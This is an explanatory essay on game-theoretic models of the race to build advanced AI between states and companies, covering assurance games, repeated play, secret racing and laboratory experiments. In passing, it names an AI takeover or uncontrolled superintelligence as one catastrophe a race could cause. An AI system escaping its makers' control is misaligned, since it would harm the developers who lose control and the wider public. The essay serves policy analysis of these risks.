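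Another danger is losing control of the system, because a technology that can overwhelm any military would then threaten its own makers. It would also have to improve very fast to give one state a decisive lead before others caught up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.

Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

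Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or assurance game. Their table fits this description only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff. In that case R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and p\* is 1/9, so a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. If the row player's payoff came first, as is usual, restraint would be dominant and there would be no dilemma.

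The low threshold comes from setting R at 10, which is an assumption. Another of their examples gives a threshold of 90 percent. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence, which it considers as bad as human extinction. A state that cares only about survival will then go ahead. This too is an assurance game, but the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not develop superintelligence.

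It also matters which payoff a danger reduces. The argument for an assurance game depends on a low T, the payoff of a state that races alone. Racing states neglect safety because a competitor is close behind, which lowers P, the payoff when both race. A state that races alone might be able to take its time, so Katzke and Futerman's point about competitive pressure largely doesn't apply to it, although their points about war and the concentration of power do.

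Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own numbers illustrate the difference. They revise the pro-racing payoffs in two steps.

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-racing view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After adding the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the boundary |

For the first revision, they list several largely independent ways a race could end in catastrophe, including an AI takeover, misuse of AI that works as intended, and preventive war. They add that many of the remedies are political, so faster technical progress would not provide them. A race would also make much safety research less useful, because finding that a system is dangerous helps little if nobody can stop its release. These points lower P from 2 to 1, but racing is still the dominant strategy.

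The second revision lowers T from 4 to 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, because dominance might require being many steps ahead, not just one. Rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the leader's models or sabotaging its data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. With T equal to R, racing is never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race, so the threshold p\* is exactly 1. The game becomes an assurance game only if T is slightly lower or R is higher. The two authors suggest that the risks may be much worse than they assumed in their numbers, since human extinction may be far worse than a rival's victory. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race.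 Part of their case against racing is that it provokes rivals to race, an effect that a fixed payoff table cannot represent.

### Leaders and laggards

All these tables give both sides the same payoffs, but one side in a real race is usually ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, study two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause completely. Four variables determine what they will do:

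- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes the winner harder to predict

In this model, unlike Armstrong and colleagues', a catastrophe can be far worse than losing, because its cost, C, can be greater than 1. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, which costs both states the same amount. A state that pauses and still wins runs no such risk.

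Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes such as extinction or a permanent loss of control. But these researchers were judging how the arrival of superintelligence will turn out, and the model requires the extra risk of racing compared with pausing. If pausing also carried some risk, the difference would be smaller than 15 points.

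Depending on the variables, the two states end up in one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. Trust is the assurance game. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the ranges of C below for a winner-take-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (0.1).

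| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal rivals) | below 1.6 | none | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | none | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | none | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues find that near-equal rivals are the most prone to race, because a little extra speed can decide who wins. In the table, equal rivals may both race even if a catastrophe would be almost nine times as bad as winning would be good. When the leader is far ahead, both will race only if C is below 1.4. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a similar result when teams know one another's capabilities. The leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so a team that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions.

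The middle row shows that a moderate lead can also prevent a pause. With C at 2, equal rivals could agree to pause, and both would keep the agreement. But if the leader has a 73 percent chance, the laggard would race even if the leader paused, and the leader, knowing this, races too. This is the mixed case from the two-player games, in which one side has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and the other has those of an assurance game.

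A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the prize is smaller or the race is less predictable. Between equal rivals, the pause is stable when C is at least 1.6. If the prize W falls from 1 to 0.7, or if uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, a C of about 0.8 is enough.

States act on the cost they perceive, so Roussel and colleagues also ask whether it is rising. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. This is evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning, which is what C measures. Roussel and colleagues themselves acknowledge that there is little room for a moratorium at present.

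### A worked example

A hypothetical example, not taken from these papers, shows the effect of each quantity. Two developers can each race or restrain themselves. If only one races, it is certain to win, and if both race, each has an even chance. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If neither races, they share the benefits of slower and safer development, and each gets 0.6. A disaster destroys the prize and leaves each with −1. The risk of disaster is zero if neither races, and otherwise depends on whether one or both do.

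If the risk with one racer is 25 percent, the lone racer's payoff is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, and the other developer's is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25. If the risk with two racers is 30 percent, each gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.05.

| Risk, one racer | Risk, two racers | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.275 | −0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 25% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.25 | Assurance game, p\* = 0.75 |
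| 25% | 70% | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.55 | −0.25 | Dominant restraint |

Greed depends on the risk of racing alone. It disappears once that risk is above 20 percent, because the lone racer then expects less than the 0.6 it would get from mutual restraint. Fear depends on how much risk a second racer adds. In the assurance game, a second racer adds only 5 percentage points, so a developer that expects its rival to race should race too. In the last row it adds 45 points, so a developer does better by letting its rival win than by racing too. Abraham and colleagues' model leaves out this last case because it assumes that a second racer adds no risk.

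The switching point of 20 percent depends heavily on the other numbers. If the prize were worth 2 instead of 1, greed would disappear only above a risk of about 47 percent. If a disaster were nine times as bad as winning is good, greed would disappear above 4 percent. If mutual restraint were worth 0.9 instead of 0.6, the switching point would be 5 percent. Two people can therefore agree that the risk of disaster is 10 percent and still disagree about which game the developers are in.

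### From countries to companies

Abraham and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman, and Roussel and colleagues all write about states. Abraham and colleagues assume that a country sets priorities and its companies follow them. But when a frontier developer says it would slow down if its rivals did, it is describing its own payoffs, which may differ from its country's.

One difference is that a company bears only part of the harm it may cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, finds that a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefits go to society at large. According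 to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI companies do not take the cost of catastrophic risk into account when they decide what to build and release.

This can be enough to change the game. If a company counts only a quarter of the disaster, its payoff in a disaster is −0.25 instead of −1. In the row of the worked example with risks of 25 and 30 percent, T then rises to about 0.69, above the 0.6 for mutual restraint, while P is 0.275 and S about −0.06. Two such companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas two countries that faced the same risks but bore the whole loss would be in an assurance game. A company may count even less of the disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they took any of society's losses into account. If companies in the worked example lost nothing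 beyond the prize, greed would persist up to a risk of 40 percent.

Yet the prize is also different for a company. World domination, if AGI made it possible, would presumably fall to a state, which could tax its leading developer or take it over. Losing to a competitor in the same country may bankrupt a company but would hardly subjugate it. If a company's share of the prize were as small as its share of the harm, all its payoffs would shrink in proportion and the game would stay the same. A company is more inclined to race than its country only if its share of the gains is larger than its share of the losses. That seems likely for harms such as fraud or cyberattacks, whose victims are mostly strangers to the company. It is less clear for human extinction, which would also kill the company's managers and their families. Managers who take that prospect seriously may well have the payoffs of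 an assurance game.

It often matters little to the public which company wins. In the row with risks of 10 and 15 percent, each developer does better by racing, but their combined payoff is 1.2 if both hold back, 0.7 if one races and 0.55 if both do. Outsiders have even more reason to want restraint, because they would suffer in a disaster without sharing the prize. They would want each company to hold back even if the other raced, as long as a second racer added any risk. Supporters of racing would object that the public also gains from having AI sooner, and that it may matter a lot whether the winner is American or Chinese.

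Governments can narrow the gap by making companies bear more of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophic risks, so that insurers would demand a minimum of safety. Tan calculates how large a developer's liability would have to be to stop premature deployment. In a race between two players who each lose D in a catastrophe, the total loss is 2D, but each player ignores the other's half, so the liability must reach 2D. Alternatively, the winner could share enough of the prize to make coming first matter less. Tan concedes that no one could enforce liability after an existential catastrophe, but thinks it would still deter developers beforehand. That seems doubtful, since developers would know that nobody would be left to sue them. Insurance partly avoids this problem because the company pays the premium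 in advance.

A government can change the payoffs of its own companies in this way, but no authority stands above the United States and China. A prisoner's dilemma among companies in one country may therefore be easier to end than one between countries. But governments' payoffs are distorted too. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party facing an election every four years may favour short-term gains over its country's long-term interest.

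The dispute over which game describes the AI race is therefore largely about the size of the prize, the risk of disaster and who would bear it. A developer is in a prisoner's dilemma if it expects a decisive prize and a small risk that would fall mostly on others. If it doubts that the prize would be decisive, or expects to suffer fully from a likely disaster, it is in an assurance game or may even do best to hold back while its rivals race. Rivals may also estimate the prize and the risk differently.

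## What changes when the race is repeated and rivals are hard to read?

In most of the models so far, each side chooses once, without knowing what the other will do. Frontier developers choose again with each new system, usually after seeing something of how their rivals behaved. A company's choice now can therefore affect what its rivals do next, which can make restraint worthwhile even for a company with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. This incentive is weaker when the race may end suddenly or a company can race in secret, and doubt about what rivals want can remove it.

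### When racing today ends restraint tomorrow

Developers A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0 round after round, and each sees what the other did after every round. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a developer gives to a payoff one round ahead, relative to the same payoff now. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.4 now if it comes one round ahead and 1.92 if it comes two rounds ahead.

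Suppose B restrains itself until A races, and then races forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. If A always restrains itself, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 / (1 − δ) in total. If A races, it gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as racing when

**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

The right-hand side is A's gain from exploiting B divided by the drop in A's payoff once B retaliates. Here it is 1/2, so A should restrain itself if it gives the next round at least half the weight of this one.

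The whole series of rounds can also be treated as a single game in which each developer chooses either the grim trigger, which is a form of conditional restraint, or racing in every round. At δ = 0.8, the total payoffs are as follows.

| | B restrains itself conditionally | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself conditionally** | 15, 15 | 8, 12 |
| **A always races** | 12, 8 | 10, 10 |

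The repeated game is an assurance game, although every round of it is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets 12 by exploiting B and 15 by holding back along with it, so greed no longer gives A a reason to race. Fear still does, but it amounts to only 2 points, the same as in a single round, because A discovers its mistake after one round and races from then on. The confidence threshold is 2 / (3 + 2), or 40 percent. It falls to 20 percent at δ = 0.9 and rises to 80 percent at δ = 0.6. Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

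Askell and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI companies. If a company expects others to reciprocate cooperation and retaliate against betrayal, it has more to gain from cooperating today and less to gain from betraying a company that cooperates. A repeated prisoner's dilemma may therefore have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt. They conclude that one-shot models such as their own are more likely to overestimate how hard a race is to stop than to underestimate it.

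A grim trigger is dangerous for companies that may misread each other, because a single mistake starts a permanent race. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, which can stop an error from setting off a cycle of distrust. Retaliation must still last long enough to deter. If B answers a breach by racing for a few rounds and then returns to restraint, A gains 1 point in the round of the breach and loses 1 point in each round of retaliation. At δ = 0.8, A's discounted loss is only 0.8 from one round of retaliation, too little to offset the gain, but 1.44 from two rounds, which is enough.

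### A race with a finish line

Retaliation deters racing only if there are future rounds. If both developers know which round is the last, both race in it, because neither can be punished afterward. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. AI developers avoid this problem because they don't know when the last round will be, but their discount factor, δ, has to allow for the chance that there will be no next round. A developer that values next year's profits at 90 percent of this year's, and sees an even chance that the race will be decided within the year, has a δ of 0.45, which is too low for restraint in the example.

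Whether the AI race has a finish line is disputed. Askell and colleagues consider the case for one speculative and think AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. In that kind of race, a betrayed company could always retaliate later, although they cite research showing that such races tend to leave one company entrenched in the lead. They also warn that if progress became very rapid, the race would be more like a one-shot game and companies would have less reason to cooperate.

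Abraham and colleagues add an end point to their model of two countries. Each round has a fixed chance that one country develops AGI, which ends the game. Until then, both earn returns from less advanced AI.

This first calculation leaves out the interim returns. In their one-shot game, a country gained G by accelerating alone, through a better chance of coming first, and lost c from the catastrophic risk of an accelerated race. With G at 2 and c at 1, the game was a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated version, if the other country uses a grim trigger, a country that breaks the agreement is ahead for only one round before its rival accelerates too. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any one round, the country gains 10 percent of G, or 0.2, by breaking the agreement. It still loses the full 1, because both countries then accelerate until AGI arrives. With these values of G and c,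 restraint is the better choice as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below one half.

In this model, a round is the time a country needs to notice and respond to a breach. A decisive prize therefore weakens the case for restraint mainly if someone could win it before the others could react. The larger the prize, the faster they must be able to react for restraint to hold. If G were 20 instead of 2, restraint would hold only if the chance of AGI in each round were below 5 percent.

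Interim returns matter more the longer the race lasts. With a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns. If mutual restraint brought in only 0.2 less per round than mutual acceleration, the total loss would be 1.8, more than the loss of 1 that restraint avoids, and the agreement would fail. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, countries can sustain cooperation if restraint has the higher interim return. For companies that depend on selling their newest models, acceleration may well have the higher interim return.

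Repetition can also intensify the race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, first models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each intensifies the competition. The two countries might have reason to cooperate only when risks such as misuse, proliferation or loss of control accumulate over time.

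The grim trigger calculation seems to give the opposite result because it assumes that every round starts afresh, so a country that has been cheated can always punish the cheat. In a real race, a lead carries over from one round to the next. A country that has fallen far behind, or whose data centres its rival has sabotaged, may be unable to retaliate. Knowing this gives both countries a reason to strike early.

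### Two companies and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies whose leads do carry over. There are no separate rounds, because the companies can change speed at any moment. Each picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

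There is no risk of disaster while both companies are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one is above it, a disaster may happen at any time, and the risk rises or stays the same as the distance above the threshold grows. If the companies pause, existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

Until then, a company's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at rate β. Since α is greater than β, both companies' profits grow if they advance together. Restraint here means pacing, in which both companies advance along the threshold at speed g and run no risk.

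The risk changes during a race, so the paper summarises it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much to the companies as it is under the actual risk. Two cutoffs divide its possible values into three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
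- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The unit of time is arbitrary, but if it is ten years, the companies discount the future at 30 percent a year. Racing then raises a company's profits by 20 percent a year, its rival's racing lowers them by 10 percent a year, and the cutoffs are disaster risks of 5 and 10 percent a year. The table gives the value of each course of action, per unit of current profit, to two companies that start level on the threshold.

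| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria | Closest two-player game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | racing | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | racing and pacing | Assurance game |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | pacing | Dominant restraint |

At a hazard of 0.3, both companies prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing. They are in a deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma, and would reject an agreement to slow down even if someone could guarantee that both would keep it. Yet a permanent race in this model is certain to end in disaster. The companies accept this because they count only their own profits, and at their discount rate the profits they would lose in a later disaster are worth little today.

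At a hazard of 0.9, the companies are in an assurance game. The paper illustrates this with a company that is on the threshold and slightly ahead, with a capability of 0.20 against its rival's 0.10. If it races, it gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profit. If it slows to the threshold's speed, its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the former leader has to resume racing without its lead and gets only 0.3396. If the rival slows down too, the former leader gets about 0.370 by the same arithmetic. The leader should therefore slow down if it is more than about 17 percent confident that its rival will do the same after catching up. It needs so little confidence because it loses little by slowing down in vain. It is safe while the rival catches up, and it can start racing again as soon as it sees that the rival won't stop.

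A larger lead can also give the leader more reason to race. With a lead of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the leader would do slightly better to race forever than to slow down at once, even if it were certain that its rival would then pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead instead makes a team more careful, because it can take precautions and still win. The result differs here because nobody ever wins outright, and a leader that slows to the threshold's speed eventually gives up its whole lead.

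At a hazard above 1.0, a developer can benefit from slowing down even if its rival never does. A leader on the threshold gains more from a short period of safety than it loses by letting its rival catch up, so racing just because the rival is racing no longer makes sense.

The paper shows that, under a suitable upper limit on the risk, permanent pacing is an equilibrium exactly when both companies prefer it to racing. The threat of racing forever after any breach is enough to sustain pacing, because each company sees a breach at once and can respond before the other gains anything. None of the three regions is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would prefer pacing but could not sustain it.

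The cutoffs also show which industries are likely to be in a deadlock. The lower cutoff depends on α − β, the growth in profits from racing when both companies race. If AI progress mostly moves customers from one company to the other, this growth is small, and even a slight risk makes both prefer pacing. If progress enlarges the whole market, the companies will want to race even when the risk is much higher. Raising α − β from 10 to 20 percent a year would raise the lower cutoff from 5 to 10 percent.

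Faster progress in safety favours pacing because the companies then give up less by staying at the threshold. Greater patience and a higher risk also favour pacing. But when the risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. Safety research can therefore make restraint more attractive without giving either company reason to believe that the other will hold back.

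Cooperation between the companies isn't always safe for everyone else. Under some conditions, both can earn more by taking turns to race ahead than by pacing, with each accepting a period of risk in return for its own turn.

### Racing out of sight

Retaliation takes longer when a company can hide what it is doing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose B discovers A's racing only after k rounds. A then gets 4 instead of 3 for k rounds before its payoff falls to 2, so it restrains itself only if δ^k is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, A restrains itself if discovery takes three rounds, but not if it takes four.

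*Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a similar result for the gap between what an AI company has built and what it has released. A company deploys a new system after a lag of L, and until then the rival can't see the system, and it earns no profit and creates no risk. A company that races in secret therefore builds a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival can respond, and it keeps this lead even if the rival then races too.

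In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is no longer than a critical value, L\*. The proof requires the risk to have an upper limit below the higher cutoff. A constant risk above the threshold meets this condition, and with the paper's example values and one unit of time set at ten years, its formula gives these limits:

| Risk of disaster per year while racing | Longest lag at which pacing holds (L\*) |
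|---|---|
| 5% | none |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | any lag |

The years depend on invented growth rates and are not estimates for real companies. But secrecy does the most damage when the companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing. At a risk of 10 percent or more, a company doesn't benefit from racing even if it is never found out.

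When the lag is longer than L\*, the prisoner's dilemma returns. With a risk of 6 percent and a lag of two years, a company that secretly races while its rival paces gets 0.416, compared with 0.400 if both pace and 0.385 if both race. The company that paces until it discovers the deception gets 0.330. These payoffs are in the order T > R > P > S. With full visibility, the same companies with the same interests would be in an assurance game, but the lag gives each an opportunity to exploit the other.

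Companies may therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy it. The paper suggests that an outside evaluator working inside the company could do this, and gives the example of METR, which tests the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Whether a developer also has a duty to admit such evaluators is a separate question.

A company also needs its rivals to see when it has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which stopping is permanent and each company receives news about the other's progress. With perfect monitoring, both companies eventually stop. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, and at most as far as a company that keeps wrongly believing its rival is about to stop. But when monitoring is very noisy, news that one company has stopped reaches the other too late for it to reciprocate. Stopping first then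 achieves nothing, and there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain.

### A rival that may never stop

So far both companies have known each other's payoffs and doubted only what the other would do. A company may also wonder whether its rival is the kind that would stop under any circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh add this doubt to their model with noisy monitoring by letting each company suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that never stops. The outcome depends on how much the companies trust each other to be rational:

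- With low trust, both race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational.
- With intermediate trust, there is one equilibrium in which they stop immediately and another in which they race to disaster.
- With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. When the odds of facing a rational rival rise tenfold, the probability of an endless race falls roughly a hundredfold.

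If the only doubt were about the rival's rationality, high trust would thus largely solve the problem. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that peace can be fragile when reasonable players also differ in their propensity to arm. Two players decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, and neither can see the other's propensity. Each almost certainly has the preferences of an assurance game, but there is a small chance that it wants to arm whatever the other does. Under some conditions, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium.

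An invented example shows how such a small chance can have so large an effect. Suppose 2 percent of AI companies would race whatever their rivals did. The other 98 percent are in an assurance game, with confidence thresholds spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. Each company faces one rival and knows only these proportions.

A company then can't be more than 98 percent confident that its rival will hold back, so those with thresholds above 98 percent will race, which brings the share of racers to about 6 percent. Confidence can now be no higher than 94 percent, so companies with thresholds above that will race too, and the share rises to 14 percent. The same reasoning then raises it to 29 percent and 58 percent. The chance that a rival will hold back is now only 42 percent, which is too low for any company, so they all race. Each company can work this out in advance, so the race starts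 at once, even though 98 of every 100 companies would have preferred mutual restraint.

The result depends on some companies needing to be nearly certain that their rivals will hold back before they do the same. If the thresholds of the 98 percent ran from 50 to 95 percent instead, a 2 percent chance of a committed racer would not be enough to make any of them race, and there would be an equilibrium in which only the committed racers raced. Frontier developers also know more about each other than players who know only a set of probabilities, so fear may spread less easily among them. However, several models in which a lone racer already causes most of the harm produce thresholds close to 100 percent whenever the prize is large, and fear starts to spread through companies with such thresholds.

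According to *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, one can regard the prisoner's dilemma as a degenerate stag hunt in which extreme hostility makes conflict a dominant strategy. The paper also suggests that theorists may favour the prisoner's dilemma partly because its single equilibrium is convenient. If so, its frequent use in models of conflict is weak evidence that real conflicts have its payoffs.

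Talking can help even when statements bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström find that if a committed armer is sufficiently unlikely, the game has an equilibrium in which the players talk first and the probability of an arms race is close to zero. This is encouraging for companies that say they would slow down if others did, but not every such statement is credible. In Skyrms's hunt, a hunter who plans to chase the hare has no reason to lie, because he gets the same whatever his partner does. In the assurance game with T = 3 and P = 2, a company that plans to race still does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it intends any. Any game of this kind also has an equilibrium in which nobody believes what the others say and talking changes nothing.

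## How do people and AI models behave in experimental races?

Economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether people believe such promises, and how often doubt keeps them from an outcome they would all prefer. Participants earn money based on their own choices and their partners' choices. More recently, researchers have put people and language models into simulated AI races.

### Assurance games in the laboratory

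In 1992 the economist Russell Cooper and colleagues published results from a laboratory stag hunt in which a player earned 1,000 points for cooperating with a cooperative partner and nothing for cooperating alone. The cautious choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did, so cooperating had the higher expected score only if a player was more than 80 percent confident that the partner would cooperate. Players changed partners and could not talk. Almost all ended up choosing cautiously, although both players in a pair would have earned 200 points more if they had cooperated.

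In other stag hunt experiments, players have reached the better equilibrium more often. They respond strongly to how risky cooperation is, and they coordinate more often when they lose more by failing to. Economists still disagree about whether the worse equilibrium is the usual outcome.

Group size matters too. The classic experiments on it are in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player picked an effort level from 1 to 7. A player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each level of the lowest effort anyone in the group had picked, minus 10 cents for each level of their own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and 70 cents if everyone picked 1, but a player who picked 7 while someone else picked 1 earned only 10 cents.

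In groups of 14 to 16, effort soon fell to the lowest level, but when the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs reached the highest. A player choosing between the highest effort, 7, and the lowest, 1, gains 60 cents by picking 7 if everyone else does too, and loses 60 cents if anyone picks 1. He should therefore pick 7 if he is more than 50 percent sure that nobody will pick 1. With 14 others who decide independently, this requires being about 95 percent sure of each one, compared with 50 percent for a single partner. In a fixed pair, one player can also pick a high effort for a few rounds to show the other that it is safe to follow.

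### When is a promise worth believing?

Cooper and colleagues also let players send messages before choosing. About half the pairs cooperated when one player could announce a choice, and about nine in ten did when both could. However, as in Skyrms's hunt, a player in this game who plans to be cautious has no reason to lie about it.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk should fail when a player wants the other to cooperate whatever she plans to do herself. In his example, R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0, which makes it an assurance game with a threshold of 7/8. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she will cooperate. If she means it, she gets 9 if he cooperates and 0 if he doesn't. If she secretly plans to defect, she gets 8 if he cooperates and 7 if he doesn't. Either way she wants him to cooperate, so she would make the same promise whatever she planned. Bob should therefore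 be no more confident that she will cooperate than he was before she promised.

The argument assumes that Alice has settled on her plan before she speaks. If she is still undecided and expects Bob to believe her, she gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by breaking it. Bob might reason that she promised in order to reach the outcome that is best for both, and that she will then want to keep her promise. This reply doesn't work in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player whose promise is believed gains by breaking it.

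The economist Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in an experiment published in 2000. In one version, a player sent a message and then chose. In another, the player chose first and then sent a message, before the partner had chosen. Messages were effective when they came first and much less so when the sender had already chosen, though on Aumann's argument they should have been useless in both versions. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested the same argument in 2001, with inconclusive results.

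Whether a player speaks before or after choosing may matter for companies as well. A developer that says it would slow down if others did is like a player who speaks before choosing if it has not yet decided on its next system, but more like one who speaks afterward if it has already ordered the chips and promised investors a release date.

### A race for a prize of £2

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han asked pairs of people to play two companies in a technological race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players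 shared the prize.

Players also earned points in every round. If both played safe, each got 1, and if both played unsafe, each got 2. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The lower payoffs for safe play reflect its cost.

Unsafe development risked a setback at the end of the race, which only the winner, or players who tied, could suffer. The probability of a setback was the share of that player's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A player who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race.

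Unsafe development is dominant in a single round, but whether it is dominant over the whole race depends on the maximum risk. Suppose each player plays either safe throughout or unsafe throughout. Two safe players each expect 9 points from the rounds plus half the prize, for a total of 59. An unsafe player facing a safe one expects 121.6 points if there is no setback. The payoffs below account for the possibility of a setback, and "restraint" means always playing safe.

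| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Threshold (p\*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | none |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 3% |

At maximum risks between about 13 and 51 percent, which the experiment did not include, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma.

The table leaves out players who are only rarely unsafe. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a player who is unsafe once and then always safe wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this player has only a 10 percent risk of a setback and expects about 99 points, compared with 59 from playing safe throughout. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

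Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. At 10 and 60 percent, both players are unsafe throughout in every equilibrium of this larger game. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and then copy each other. A race can therefore look like an assurance game when the only choices are full restraint and full racing, but not be one when small breaches are possible.

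The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people did not play more safely at 90 percent than at 60. The thresholds in the table fall from 68 to 3 percent between these two groups, so players who weighed the payoffs as the theory assumes should have behaved very differently in each. The higher figure at 10 percent is only weak evidence that risk affects behavior, because the researchers added that group later and recruited it from a different mix of countries.

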